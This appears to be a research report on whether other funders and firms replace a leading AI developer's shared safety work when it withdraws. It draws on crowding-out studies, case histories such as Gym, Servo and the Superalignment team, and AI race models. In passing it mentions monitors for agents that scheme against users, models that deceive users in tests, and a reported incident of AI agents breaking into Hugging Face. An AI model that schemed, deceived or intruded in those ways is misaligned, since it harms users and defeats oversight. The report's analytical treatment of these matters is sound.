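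The amount that remains is larger, but the share lost may not be any smaller. With β at 0.05, the two companies with 60 would have been giving about 13 between them before the leader left, out of a total of about 31. The total then falls to 20, a loss of 36 percent, compared with 33 percent in the original example. The two companies replace only 38 percent of what the leader gave, compared with 67 percent in the original example. A company that publishes research to attract recruits has that reason to publish regardless of what its rivals do, so it has less reason to publish more when one of them stops.

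Reputation might work differently, because companies compete for it. If the best-known supplier of safety research withdrew, a rival could try to win over the customers and researchers who had admired it. Rivals would then have more to gain from contributing than they did before, an effect the formula leaves out. But if customers stopped caring about safety, the leader and its likely successors would lose this motive at the same time.

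Private benefits also favour some kinds of work over others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model provider may invest too little, because the product firms don't fully compensate it for the benefits they get from its safety spending. The leading developers are mostly in the provider's position. However, Tsoy's analysis is about companies making their own systems safer, and a developer could do plenty of that work without sharing it.

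People who aren't customers have less influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may not have enough reason to invest in research that would reduce them. It gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of people who didn't consent. The victim suffers much of the harm and may never have bought anything from the developer. If a leading developer withdrew, research that mainly protects such people would probably rely more on foundations and governments.

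### How far givers make up for one another

Economists have measured how people respond to each other's contributions, usually by estimating how much one source of money "crowds out" another. If a person gives 60 cents less when somebody else gives a dollar more, crowding out is 60 percent. A withdrawal reverses this, so the same person would probably replace about 60 cents of each dollar lost. In the basic example with the 20 percent rule, a single remaining company replaces 80 cents of each dollar lost.

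Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 85 University of Pittsburgh students with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The student received $40 or $46 and could give any part of it toward books for the child, on top of a fixed gift from a foundation. No other donor was buying books for that child, so the student couldn't rely on other donors. Each student made six decisions, with the foundation's gift ranging from $4 to $34, and the researchers carried out one at random. The average gift was $20.82.

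In some comparisons, the foundation gave $6 more while the student had $6 less to spend. If students cared only about the total spent on books, they would have cut their own gifts by the full $6. They cut 94 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation when its gift was small, and 77 cents when it was large. Correcting for students who gave nothing or everything raises these figures to 97 and 82 cents.

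A withdrawal is more like the comparisons in which the foundation's gift changed and the student's own money didn't. In those, students offset 64 cents of each dollar when the foundation's gift was small and 42 cents when it was large. These students gave roughly 32 to 41 cents of each extra dollar of their own, so the basic model, in which people care only about the total, predicts that they would offset about 59 to 68 cents. The 64 cents is within that range, but the 42 cents is well below it, which is consistent with the idea that people also gain something from giving.

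This experiment is good evidence about motives because the researchers controlled what each student knew and who else was giving. It is less useful for estimating what would happen among AI companies, because the students had the money in hand, could respond immediately and had no other donor to wait for, which should have made replacement easier. Earlier laboratory studies also produced results ranging from no offsetting to complete offsetting.

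*Are church and state substitutes?* (Hungerman 2005), a field study of an actual government cut, found a weaker response. It examined the American welfare law of 1996, which made many non-citizens ineligible for benefits such as food stamps. Churches also help people in poverty, so one might expect them to do more after the cut. Hungerman used records from 1994 to 2000 for every congregation in the Presbyterian Church (USA), more than 11,000 of them. He compared churches in areas with many non-citizens, where the law had more effect, with churches elsewhere.

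Donations to Presbyterian churches and the churches' community spending rose more where the cuts affected more people. Hungerman extended this result to all denominations and estimated that churches replaced between 20 and 38 cents of each dollar the government withdrew. Comparing areas helps separate the law's effect from national changes such as an economic boom. The estimate for all denominations is less certain because Presbyterians may not be typical. Some of the help churches gave may also have been quite unlike the benefits people had lost.

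Church charity was also small compared with government relief. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman studied the opposite change, the New Deal's large expansion of government relief in the 1930s. They estimated that church charity fell by 30 percent in response, but the drop equaled only 3 percent of New Deal spending. If the government had then withdrawn its relief, churches could have returned to their old level of charity and still replaced very little of it.

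If the leader withdrew its entire 20, the others would supply between 4 and 7.6 at the replacement rates Hungerman found, or between 8.4 and 12.8 at the students' rates. All of these amounts are below the assumed minimum of 15, but both studies measured how people reacted to fairly small changes, not to the loss of a main supplier. AI companies might replace more than churches did because some are nearly as large as the leader, or less because they compete with one another and can wait.

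## What happened when main sponsors left

No leading developer has ended all its shared safety work at once. But companies and funders have dropped particular tools, teams and grant programmes, some of them important to their users. In most of the cases below, somebody eventually took over, often with less money than the original sponsor had. The wait for a successor ranged from no time to nearly two and a half years.

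### OpenAI's Gym and Safety Gym

In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, free software for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and receives a reward that depends on what it does. Gym gave every environment the same set of commands, so a researcher could try one learning method on many of them without rewriting it. Gym wasn't specifically a safety tool, but by October 2022 people had installed it more than 43 million times, and over 32,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub used it.

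OpenAI never announced that it was leaving Gym. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that took over, OpenAI put little into Gym after the first release, and maintenance dwindled until it stopped in late 2020. In early 2021, OpenAI gave control of the code to a group of volunteers who had just built PettingZoo, a similar library for several AI agents at once. Gym had no maintainer for only a few months, but the earlier neglect had done damage, and the software often no longer installed correctly.

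The volunteers fixed the bugs, removed dependencies on obsolete software and wrote the first full documentation. In October 2022 they moved development to their own copy, Gymnasium, which most users could adopt by changing one line of code. This account comes from the foundation that took over Gym, which was asking for donations at the time and had some reason to stress how bad things had been. Still, OpenAI did hand over the project, and the foundation understood that OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further.

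Gymnasium has since become better than the Gym software OpenAI left behind. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one change that matters for how systems learn. Gymnasium reports separately whether an episode ended because the task was over or because time ran out, which Gym did not clearly distinguish. If a simulated car is about to crash when time runs out, the learning method should still count the crash, whereas a crash just beyond the finish line doesn't count because the race is already over. None of the paper's sixteen authors lists OpenAI as an employer.

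Volunteers did all of the Farama Foundation's work up to October 2022. Its *About* page now lists 12 core members and more than 800 contributors, but the foundation still asks for donations to pay for full-time engineers. Evidently a library like this needs few enough resources that volunteers can run it, though they could also leave, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a closer match to shared safety work. It introduced a set of simulated robots that have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without running into things. The researcher scores task performance and unsafe behaviour separately. To explain why, OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, a car that earns enough may learn to drive recklessly and pay the fines. OpenAI favoured a method in which the researcher chooses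 an acceptable collision rate and the fine rises during training until the car meets it. OpenAI hoped that open systems of this kind would help developers work together on safety.

OpenAI later archived Safety Gym, with a notice that users should expect no updates. Ecosyste.ms' index entry, *Safety Gym*, reproduces the notice but doesn't show when OpenAI added it. Safety Gym also relied on another OpenAI package, mujoco-py, to connect to the MuJoCo physics simulator, and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021. Safety Gym became steadily harder to use as the systems around it changed and its code did not.

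In January 2023, about fourteen months after the last change to mujoco-py, a group at Peking University began a successor, Safety-Gymnasium. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the original three robots, added two more and included tasks for several robots at once. The group tested 16 learning methods in 54 environments. Users could install it with a single command, whereas the original had been cumbersome to install. Google DeepMind had unintentionally helped by buying the MuJoCo simulator in 2021, making it free and later publishing its code. This let the Peking group connect to the simulator directly and drop OpenAI's package.

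Researchers still had some tools during the gap, because other groups had built safe-control-gym and MetaDrive. The successor, *safety-gymnasium*, has also had little activity, with 718 downloads in a month and only two accepted code changes in a year, according to Ecosyste.ms. The package's developers may have moved on, but demand may also have fallen as safety researchers, like OpenAI, turned from simulated robots to language models. If users and sponsor left for the same reason, the end of Safety Gym did less harm than its neglected code suggests.

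### The Superalignment team and its grants

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

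The promised computing power had fallen short well before then. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year or most of it in the fourth year. All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, also said publicly that it had struggled for computing power. An outsider who counted this promise as part of the supply of safety research in 2023 would have greatly overestimated that supply.

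Some of the team's work outlasted it. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, and other researchers could continue them. In June 2024, after the team had gone, OpenAI published its work on identifying the concepts GPT-4 uses internally. Research can take months to reach publication, so a count of papers would have been slow to show the loss.

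Many of the people also continued their work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and led a team working on similar problems. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over much of its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) names seven other researchers who left OpenAI, including Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, who had both worked on supervising stronger models with weaker ones. Anthropic already had a large safety programme and competed with OpenAI for staff, so it could absorb experienced people quickly.

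It is less clear how much research the move to Anthropic saved. If Anthropic would otherwise have hired other people for the same work, the field kept only part of what OpenAI lost. If good safety researchers were scarce, the field kept most of it. In either case, Leike could take his knowledge of methods to Anthropic but not his access to OpenAI's models. The team's departure also did not permanently settle OpenAI's approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* lists the team as the first of several dissolved safety teams, followed by one on preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks.

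The team also had a grant programme for outside researchers, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which OpenAI launched in December 2023 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It offered $10 million in total. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Schmidt reportedly supplied at least half of the money, so the programme may have depended less on OpenAI than its name implies.

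At least some of the Fast Grants continued after OpenAI disbanded the team that ran them. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced one in November 2024, six months after the team was disbanded. Oxford put the acceptance rate below 2 percent, which suggests that the programme had many more capable applicants than it could fund. But there appears to have been no second round, and OpenAI's next comparable grant for outside alignment research seems to be the $7.5 million it gave to the UK's Alignment Project. The UK government announced that grant on 20 February 2026, just over two years after the Fast Grants began.

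By then, other funders had created something similar. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, foundations and companies, not including OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The project funded about 7 percent of the applications. OpenAI joined for the final stage, so in this case the old sponsor came back, but as a minority partner in a programme that someone else ran. OpenAI has since started a pilot fellowship for outside safety researchers, scheduled to run from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

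The UK institute isn't a permanent replacement either. In February 2026 it expected to open another round that summer, but it has since said a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

### Three funds that stopped giving

The FTX Future Fund disappeared faster than any other sponsor discussed here. Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX created it in February 2022 to fund work on humanity's long-term prospects, and said it might give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. In November FTX could not repay its customers. The fund's staff resigned on the 10th, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

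A sponsor's withdrawal usually stops future funding but doesn't affect past grants. FTX's bankruptcy put some past grants in doubt as well, particularly those paid in the previous three months, because its new managers could try to recover the money for creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's managers also went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. A group in this position might have to stop hiring and set aside money it had planned to spend.

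The two largest remaining funders offered emergency help. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered quick grants. But Open Philanthropy had less to give than a year earlier, because much of its wealth came from shares in Meta, which lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. The European governments that cut health aid in 2025 were in a similar position.

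Even so, AI safety funding declined but did not collapse. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so most of the organisations it supported had previously operated without it. Some replacements were much smaller. The Future Fund had offered individual prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI, while Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest offered $225,000 in total. The loss from projects that nobody started is probably larger, but there is no good way to measure it.

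The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has declined much more slowly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropists, and it began with just over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced its own closure. The Forum then took over the administration and kept the fund running.

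In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. They included SecureBio, which would test whether AI agents could carry out tasks leading to large-scale harm, and Apollo Research, which would build monitors for agents that scheme against their users. The announcement came about a year after the fund asked for proposals in late 2024, and the change of administrator may have caused some of the delay.

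The Frontier Model Forum now plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grantees or other news from the fund in 2026 up to 1 November, and thinks it is winding down. None of the four companies seems to have withdrawn. They contributed a fixed amount, the fund has spent most of it, and apparently nobody has added more. For applicants, the result is much the same as a withdrawal, although there was never a decision they could object to.

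The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, tried to hand over its role before it closed in August 2026. It used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many to individuals, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. Its public database shows only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. When it closed, it left about $900,000 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and put most of the rest into another fund's grant round for existing applicants. By November the successor had not published any grants.

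BlueDot Impact, the AI safety training organisation, had meanwhile made nearly 1,300 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026. Its average grant is about $7,200, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund typically gave between $10,000 and $150,000, so BlueDot is a better replacement for people who need a few weeks' expenses than for those who need a year's salary. A new organisation now makes the grants, but it partly depends on Coefficient Giving, as much of the field does.

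### Rust and Servo after Mozilla's layoffs

Older software projects can be followed over a longer period. In August 2020 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. It had been the main sponsor of Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit, and Servo, an experimental browser engine written in Rust. A browser engine turns a website's code into a page on the screen.

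Rust recovered quickly. A week after the layoffs, its core team and Mozilla announced that they would create an independent foundation to hold its trademarks and other assets. The foundation opened in February 2021 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla as its founding members. The five companies made a two-year commitment and promised a budget of a million dollars. In the six months between the layoffs and the opening, the project kept releasing a new version every six weeks. Some contributors lost their jobs, but others already worked elsewhere, and Amazon was hiring Rust developers before the foundation opened.

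The five companies were much like Schelling's k-group, since together they could pay without waiting for other Rust users. They were also buying influence over software they relied on, because founding members had seats on the foundation's board.

After Mozilla laid off the Servo team, the Linux Foundation agreed in November 2020 to host the project. The code was open and anyone could have continued the work, but almost nobody did. The number of accepted changes fell from nearly a thousand in 2019 to fewer than a hundred in 2022. In January 2023, about 29 months after the layoffs, the Spanish software cooperative Igalia used outside funding to put a team of paid engineers on Servo. By 2024 the project was accepting more changes than in the years just before the layoffs.

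Servo had much less to offer a potential sponsor in 2020. Firefox had already adopted the parts it wanted, including a faster way to work out the style of a page. Companies that needed a complete browser engine could use Chromium, which Google gives away. Servo was unfinished and needed continual work to keep up with changes in websites. Another independent engine might have benefited the public, but the benefit would have been spread across all web users, so it was hard for any one company to justify the expense.

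These two projects make an unusually good comparison because they lost the same sponsor in the same month and both had open licences. They differed mainly in that large companies already used Rust, while a browser engine needs a great deal of work before it is useful to them. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the projects' different outcomes.

### The CVE catalogue's one-day warning

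The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that software makers, security vendors and network operators can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run the catalogue since 1999 with money from the US government. The catalogue grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024.

A letter from MITRE to the catalogue's board, leaked on 15 April 2025, warned that the government's contract would expire the next day. On 16 April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended the contract by eleven months, and the service never stopped. The catalogue has continued past the end of that extension.

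Several groups were willing to try to take over if CISA had not. On the day of the rescue, some of the catalogue's board members announced a CVE Foundation, which they had been planning for a year because they worried about depending on a single government. A Luxembourg security centre launched a decentralised numbering system, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May. Hundreds of software companies and other organisations were already allowed to assign CVE numbers, and could have continued for a short time with numbers they had reserved.

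Having several successors might have created a different problem. The CVE catalogue is useful because everyone uses the same number for the same flaw. If three successors had each numbered flaws differently, users would have lost most of that benefit. Eichengreen thought the Bank of England had mattered mainly because other central banks knew whom to follow, and the catalogue similarly depends on agreement about whose numbers to use. Nobody found out whether its users would have agreed on a successor in time.

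A cutback to a related service is an example of a partial loss. In February 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, sharply reduced the analysis it adds to CVE entries, such as ratings of how severe each flaw is. Thousands of flaws accumulated without this analysis. CISA and private companies supplied some of the missing information, so users still had a service, though it was slower and less complete.

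### Why some goods recovered faster

| Case | What happened to the support | Who replaced it | How long the gap lasted | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | OpenAI's upkeep stopped in late 2020 | Volunteers, later the Farama Foundation | A few months, after a long decline | Reliable installation and bug fixes |
| Safety Gym | OpenAI archived it; the date is unclear | A Peking University group | Probably a year or more | A supported version of the benchmark |
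| Superalignment team | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 | Anthropic and others, in part | Weeks or months for people who changed employer | Planned research on OpenAI's models |
| Superalignment grants | No second round appeared | The UK-run Alignment Project, in part | Fourteen months from the team's end to the new fund | Repeat funding from a developer |
| FTX Future Fund | It collapsed in November 2022 | Existing funders, in part | Weeks for emergency help, longer for other projects | Promised grants and some past ones |
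| AI Safety Fund | Most of the money is spent | No direct successor | No new grantees in 2026 up to November | A joint fund backed by four developers |
| Rust | Mozilla cut staff in August 2020 | A foundation with five large members | No break in releases; six months to new shared funding | Some contributors' time |
| Servo | Mozilla laid off its team in August 2020 | Igalia | About 29 months | Most development work |
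| CVE catalogue | Its contract nearly expired in April 2025 | CISA renewed its own support | None | Confidence in the funding |

These cases count against the premise that nobody replaces a departing sponsor, if partial replacement counts. They give more support to the fear that replacement will come too late. Servo is the clearest temporary collapse, because anyone who needed an actively developed independent browser engine in 2021 or 2022 didn't have one. The supply of most of the other goods declined rather than collapsed. Someone who had already spent a promised FTX grant would reasonably call their own situation a collapse, but the field as a whole still had funding.

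A delay in replacing a sponsor does more harm when the good it funded loses value quickly without upkeep. Suppose that a set of AI tests loses 40 percent of its value each year without upkeep, as in the earlier benchmark example. It would keep about 88 percent of its value after a three-month gap, 55 percent after fourteen months, and only 29 percent after a gap as long as Servo's. Mathematical results about AI systems might lose almost nothing over the same periods. People who depend on a developer for test questions therefore need a successor much sooner than those who depend on it for proofs.

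When upkeep is expensive, the best protection for a shared good seems to be large companies that need it, which Rust had and Servo lacked. But the companies have to want the good itself, and a safety test that mainly reveals faults in their own products may attract them less. Large companies also depended on the CVE catalogue, but the quickest rescue came from the agency that was already paying for it. When upkeep is cheap, volunteers may be enough. They rescued Gym, although none of the many companies using reinforcement learning took it over.

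Open licences allowed others to take over the projects but didn't ensure that anyone would. The Peking group could build on Safety Gym without waiting for OpenAI to change its mind, and Igalia could resume work on Servo's code after more than two years. But Servo's licence was just as open in 2021, when almost nobody was working on it. Grants have no equivalent of a licence, because another funder can copy the application form and hire the same reviewers but still has to find the money. Good records would still help. The UK institute could use OpenAI's $7.5 million quickly because it already had expert-reviewed proposals.

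The effect of advance warning is unclear, but it seems to help mainly if it prompts somebody to assemble a team and secure the right to take over before the sponsor leaves. Rust's users had little notice of Mozilla's layoffs, and the language recovered anyway because many of the people who understood it were still working on it. Gym's users could have organised during years of declining upkeep, but nobody took control until the project had stopped. The CVE Foundation's organisers used their year of preparation better, although nobody has tested whether they could run the catalogue.

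Having a team ready to take over may matter more than any of these. The volunteers who took over Gym had recently finished PettingZoo, Rust had contributors at other companies, and Anthropic had a safety group that Leike could join. Servo's engineers lost their jobs together, and the project resumed only when someone paid for a new team. This suggests asking, before a sponsor withdraws, how many people outside it could run the tool within a month. An open licence may be of little use at first if only one developer's staff understand the tool.

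### Reasons to expect a worse result next time

Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate of recovery, and they aren't independent, since five involve OpenAI and two involve the same round of layoffs at Mozilla. What counts as recovery also varies between cases. Gym's new maintainers are a fairly complete replacement, while a government fund that supports some of the same subjects as an old OpenAI programme is a much looser one. If only close replacements counted, Gym, Safety Gym, Rust and eventually Servo would qualify, but the funding cases would look considerably worse.

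Successful rescues are easier to find than abandoned projects. The Farama Foundation had a reason to explain what had gone wrong with Gym, because it wanted users to switch and donors to contribute. When nobody rescues a small safety tool, its last users may just stop mentioning it. A fairer test would take every safety tool released in one year, such as 2020, and check which ones still worked five years later. It would also need to check whether people still wanted the ones that didn't, since losing a tool that nobody needs matters little. No such study seems to exist.

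In the recent cases, total funding for the field was also growing. By Manifund's estimates, AI safety funders were on course to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so a researcher whom the AI Safety Fund no longer supported had other places to apply. The FTX collapse is a better guide to a bad year for funding, because Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, was also losing wealth at the time. It still helped, but it had to choose between FTX's former grantees and its own.

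Outsiders could take over everything in the table except the Superalignment team's work on OpenAI's own models. They could copy code, hire researchers or raise new money, but none of that would give them access to a developer's unreleased models.

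## Whether a shortfall would spread

The fifth premise is that a collapse in shared safety work would destabilise the whole field. In the 1930s much of the damage spread because countries protected themselves at one another's expense, for example with tariffs. AI developers might do something similar if each responded to a withdrawal by cutting its own precautions. A withdrawal could also make safety results harder to compare, leave every company exposed to an accident at any one of them, or coincide with a decline in all other funding.

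### Rivals that cut their own precautions

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how safety cuts can spread. One company spends less on safety and security so that it can develop faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives the rivals a reason to make similar cuts.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e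 is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

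s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 percent.

More surprisingly, the teams can become more dangerous when they know more. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

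| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability range, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Low capability range, low enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everything is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it, but a leader that knows it is far ahead has no need to cut. In the first row, close races are common enough to make public knowledge the most dangerous case. In the second row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is still the safest.

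In this model, safety means the precautions a team takes with its own system, so the model fits cuts to a developer's own safety work better than cuts to its grants for shared research. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the UK's Alignment Project is less than 0.04 percent of the $20 billion the company has been trying to raise. Cancelling it would barely speed up OpenAI's work, so rivals would have little reason to respond. A developer that disbanded its own safety teams, or skipped weeks of testing before each release, might gain enough time to worry its rivals.

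A lack of shared research could also encourage racing indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If the disaster then has a constant hazard rate λ, two equally advanced firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever when:

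λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. Suppose this is 10 percent and the hazard is 6 percent, both per year. If safety advances at half of top speed, the right-hand side is 5 percent, which is below the hazard, so keeping pace is worth more than racing. If a withdrawal slowed safety to 30 percent of top speed, the right-hand side would rise to 7 percent, above the hazard, and racing would be worth more. The paper reaches the same general conclusion about which behaviour is stable, although even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing. Nobody has measured how much one developer's shared work adds to g.

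*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect winning to have negative value. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026). If so, a leader that dropped its commitment would probably lead them to speed up.

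Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects a weaker response. When one lab slows to the pace that would suit all of them jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way. Speed also seems to matter more than safety spending. In an illustrative scenario with three racing labs, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers this to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. Both results depend on the assumed 75 percent, but they imply that a withdrawal would do more harm by leading labs to speed up than by reducing research budgets.

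Some models also predict caution. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies grow more alike, but that firms may hold back and learn from a rival's experiments. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is behind and faces only moderate hostility doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

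*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they went on to win or tie. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind.

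This looks like the sequence in the 2019 paper, but the researchers found that sequence only through exploratory analysis. The data did not support their two preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the size of the risk and players' attitudes to it. The setback in that study also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt every developer.

Evidence from inside companies is mostly anecdotal. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. His account supports the idea that developers feel competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that any of them has cut its precautions because another company cut shared work.

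### Safety results that nobody can compare

Shared tests give developers information about one another. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that such information intensifies the race, losing the tests might calm it a little. Later models mostly support the opposite conclusion.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn that the gap with a rival is wide, but cut safety drastically when they learn that it is narrow. On balance, the paper finds public information less risky than private information, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

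Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch a rival and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms may race forever if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. But faster detection can also make an early stop less likely for a while, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

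The later models seem closer to how developers behave. *Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Developers can't rely much on each other's promises to pause if nobody can check whether they are kept.

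Safety information can still provoke a rival to speed up. A warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that the developer issuing it has made progress, as Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its own cybersecurity tools. Ding says public records can't show whether the warning affected OpenAI's release schedule. In Ding's model, a company that warns others only to reduce a shared accident risk still lowers that risk overall, even if its rival speeds up. A leader that stopped publishing warnings would provoke its rivals less, but software makers would lose the chance to fix the flaws it found.

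Losing comparable test results could also weaken safety, though more slowly. Suppose one developer reports that its model deceived users in 2 percent of test scenarios, and a second developer reports 6 percent in different scenarios. The second model may be worse, or its developer may have written harder tests. If customers can't tell which is true, they have less reason to choose the more careful company, which then earns less from being careful. Each developer might also pick the tests on which its own models do best.

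One company's exit is unlikely to cause a wider shortfall by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Meridian Labs maintain several of the main tests and tools, so the remaining developers could still compare their results. Outsiders would mainly lose information about that company's unreleased models, which would be serious if those models were the most capable in the world.

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies also agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes as four layers of safety controls and audits. Because the accord doesn't depend on one developer's goodwill, it might keep a minimum of checking in place after a withdrawal. But it has no penalties, so a company that had decided to leave would lose little by breaking it.

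### One company's accident and everyone's reputation

An accident at one AI company might lead a government to restrict them all, or lead customers to distrust them all, much as one bank's failure in 1931 led customers to distrust other banks. The risk would be greater if common tests had lapsed, because a careful company would have no convincing way to show that it was different.

Some signs suggest that trouble at one developer affects how people see the others. During a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026, the analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this kind of government intervention has a "chilling effect" on research. After Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted mock warnings for investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gizmodo relayed a report that Anthropic's prospectus would list public hostility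 to AI as a key risk, and much of that hostility is toward the whole industry. An analyst's opinion, a satirical column and a second-hand report are fairly weak evidence that one company's accident would do lasting damage to another.

Investors seem to have treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) put its value at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, then lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

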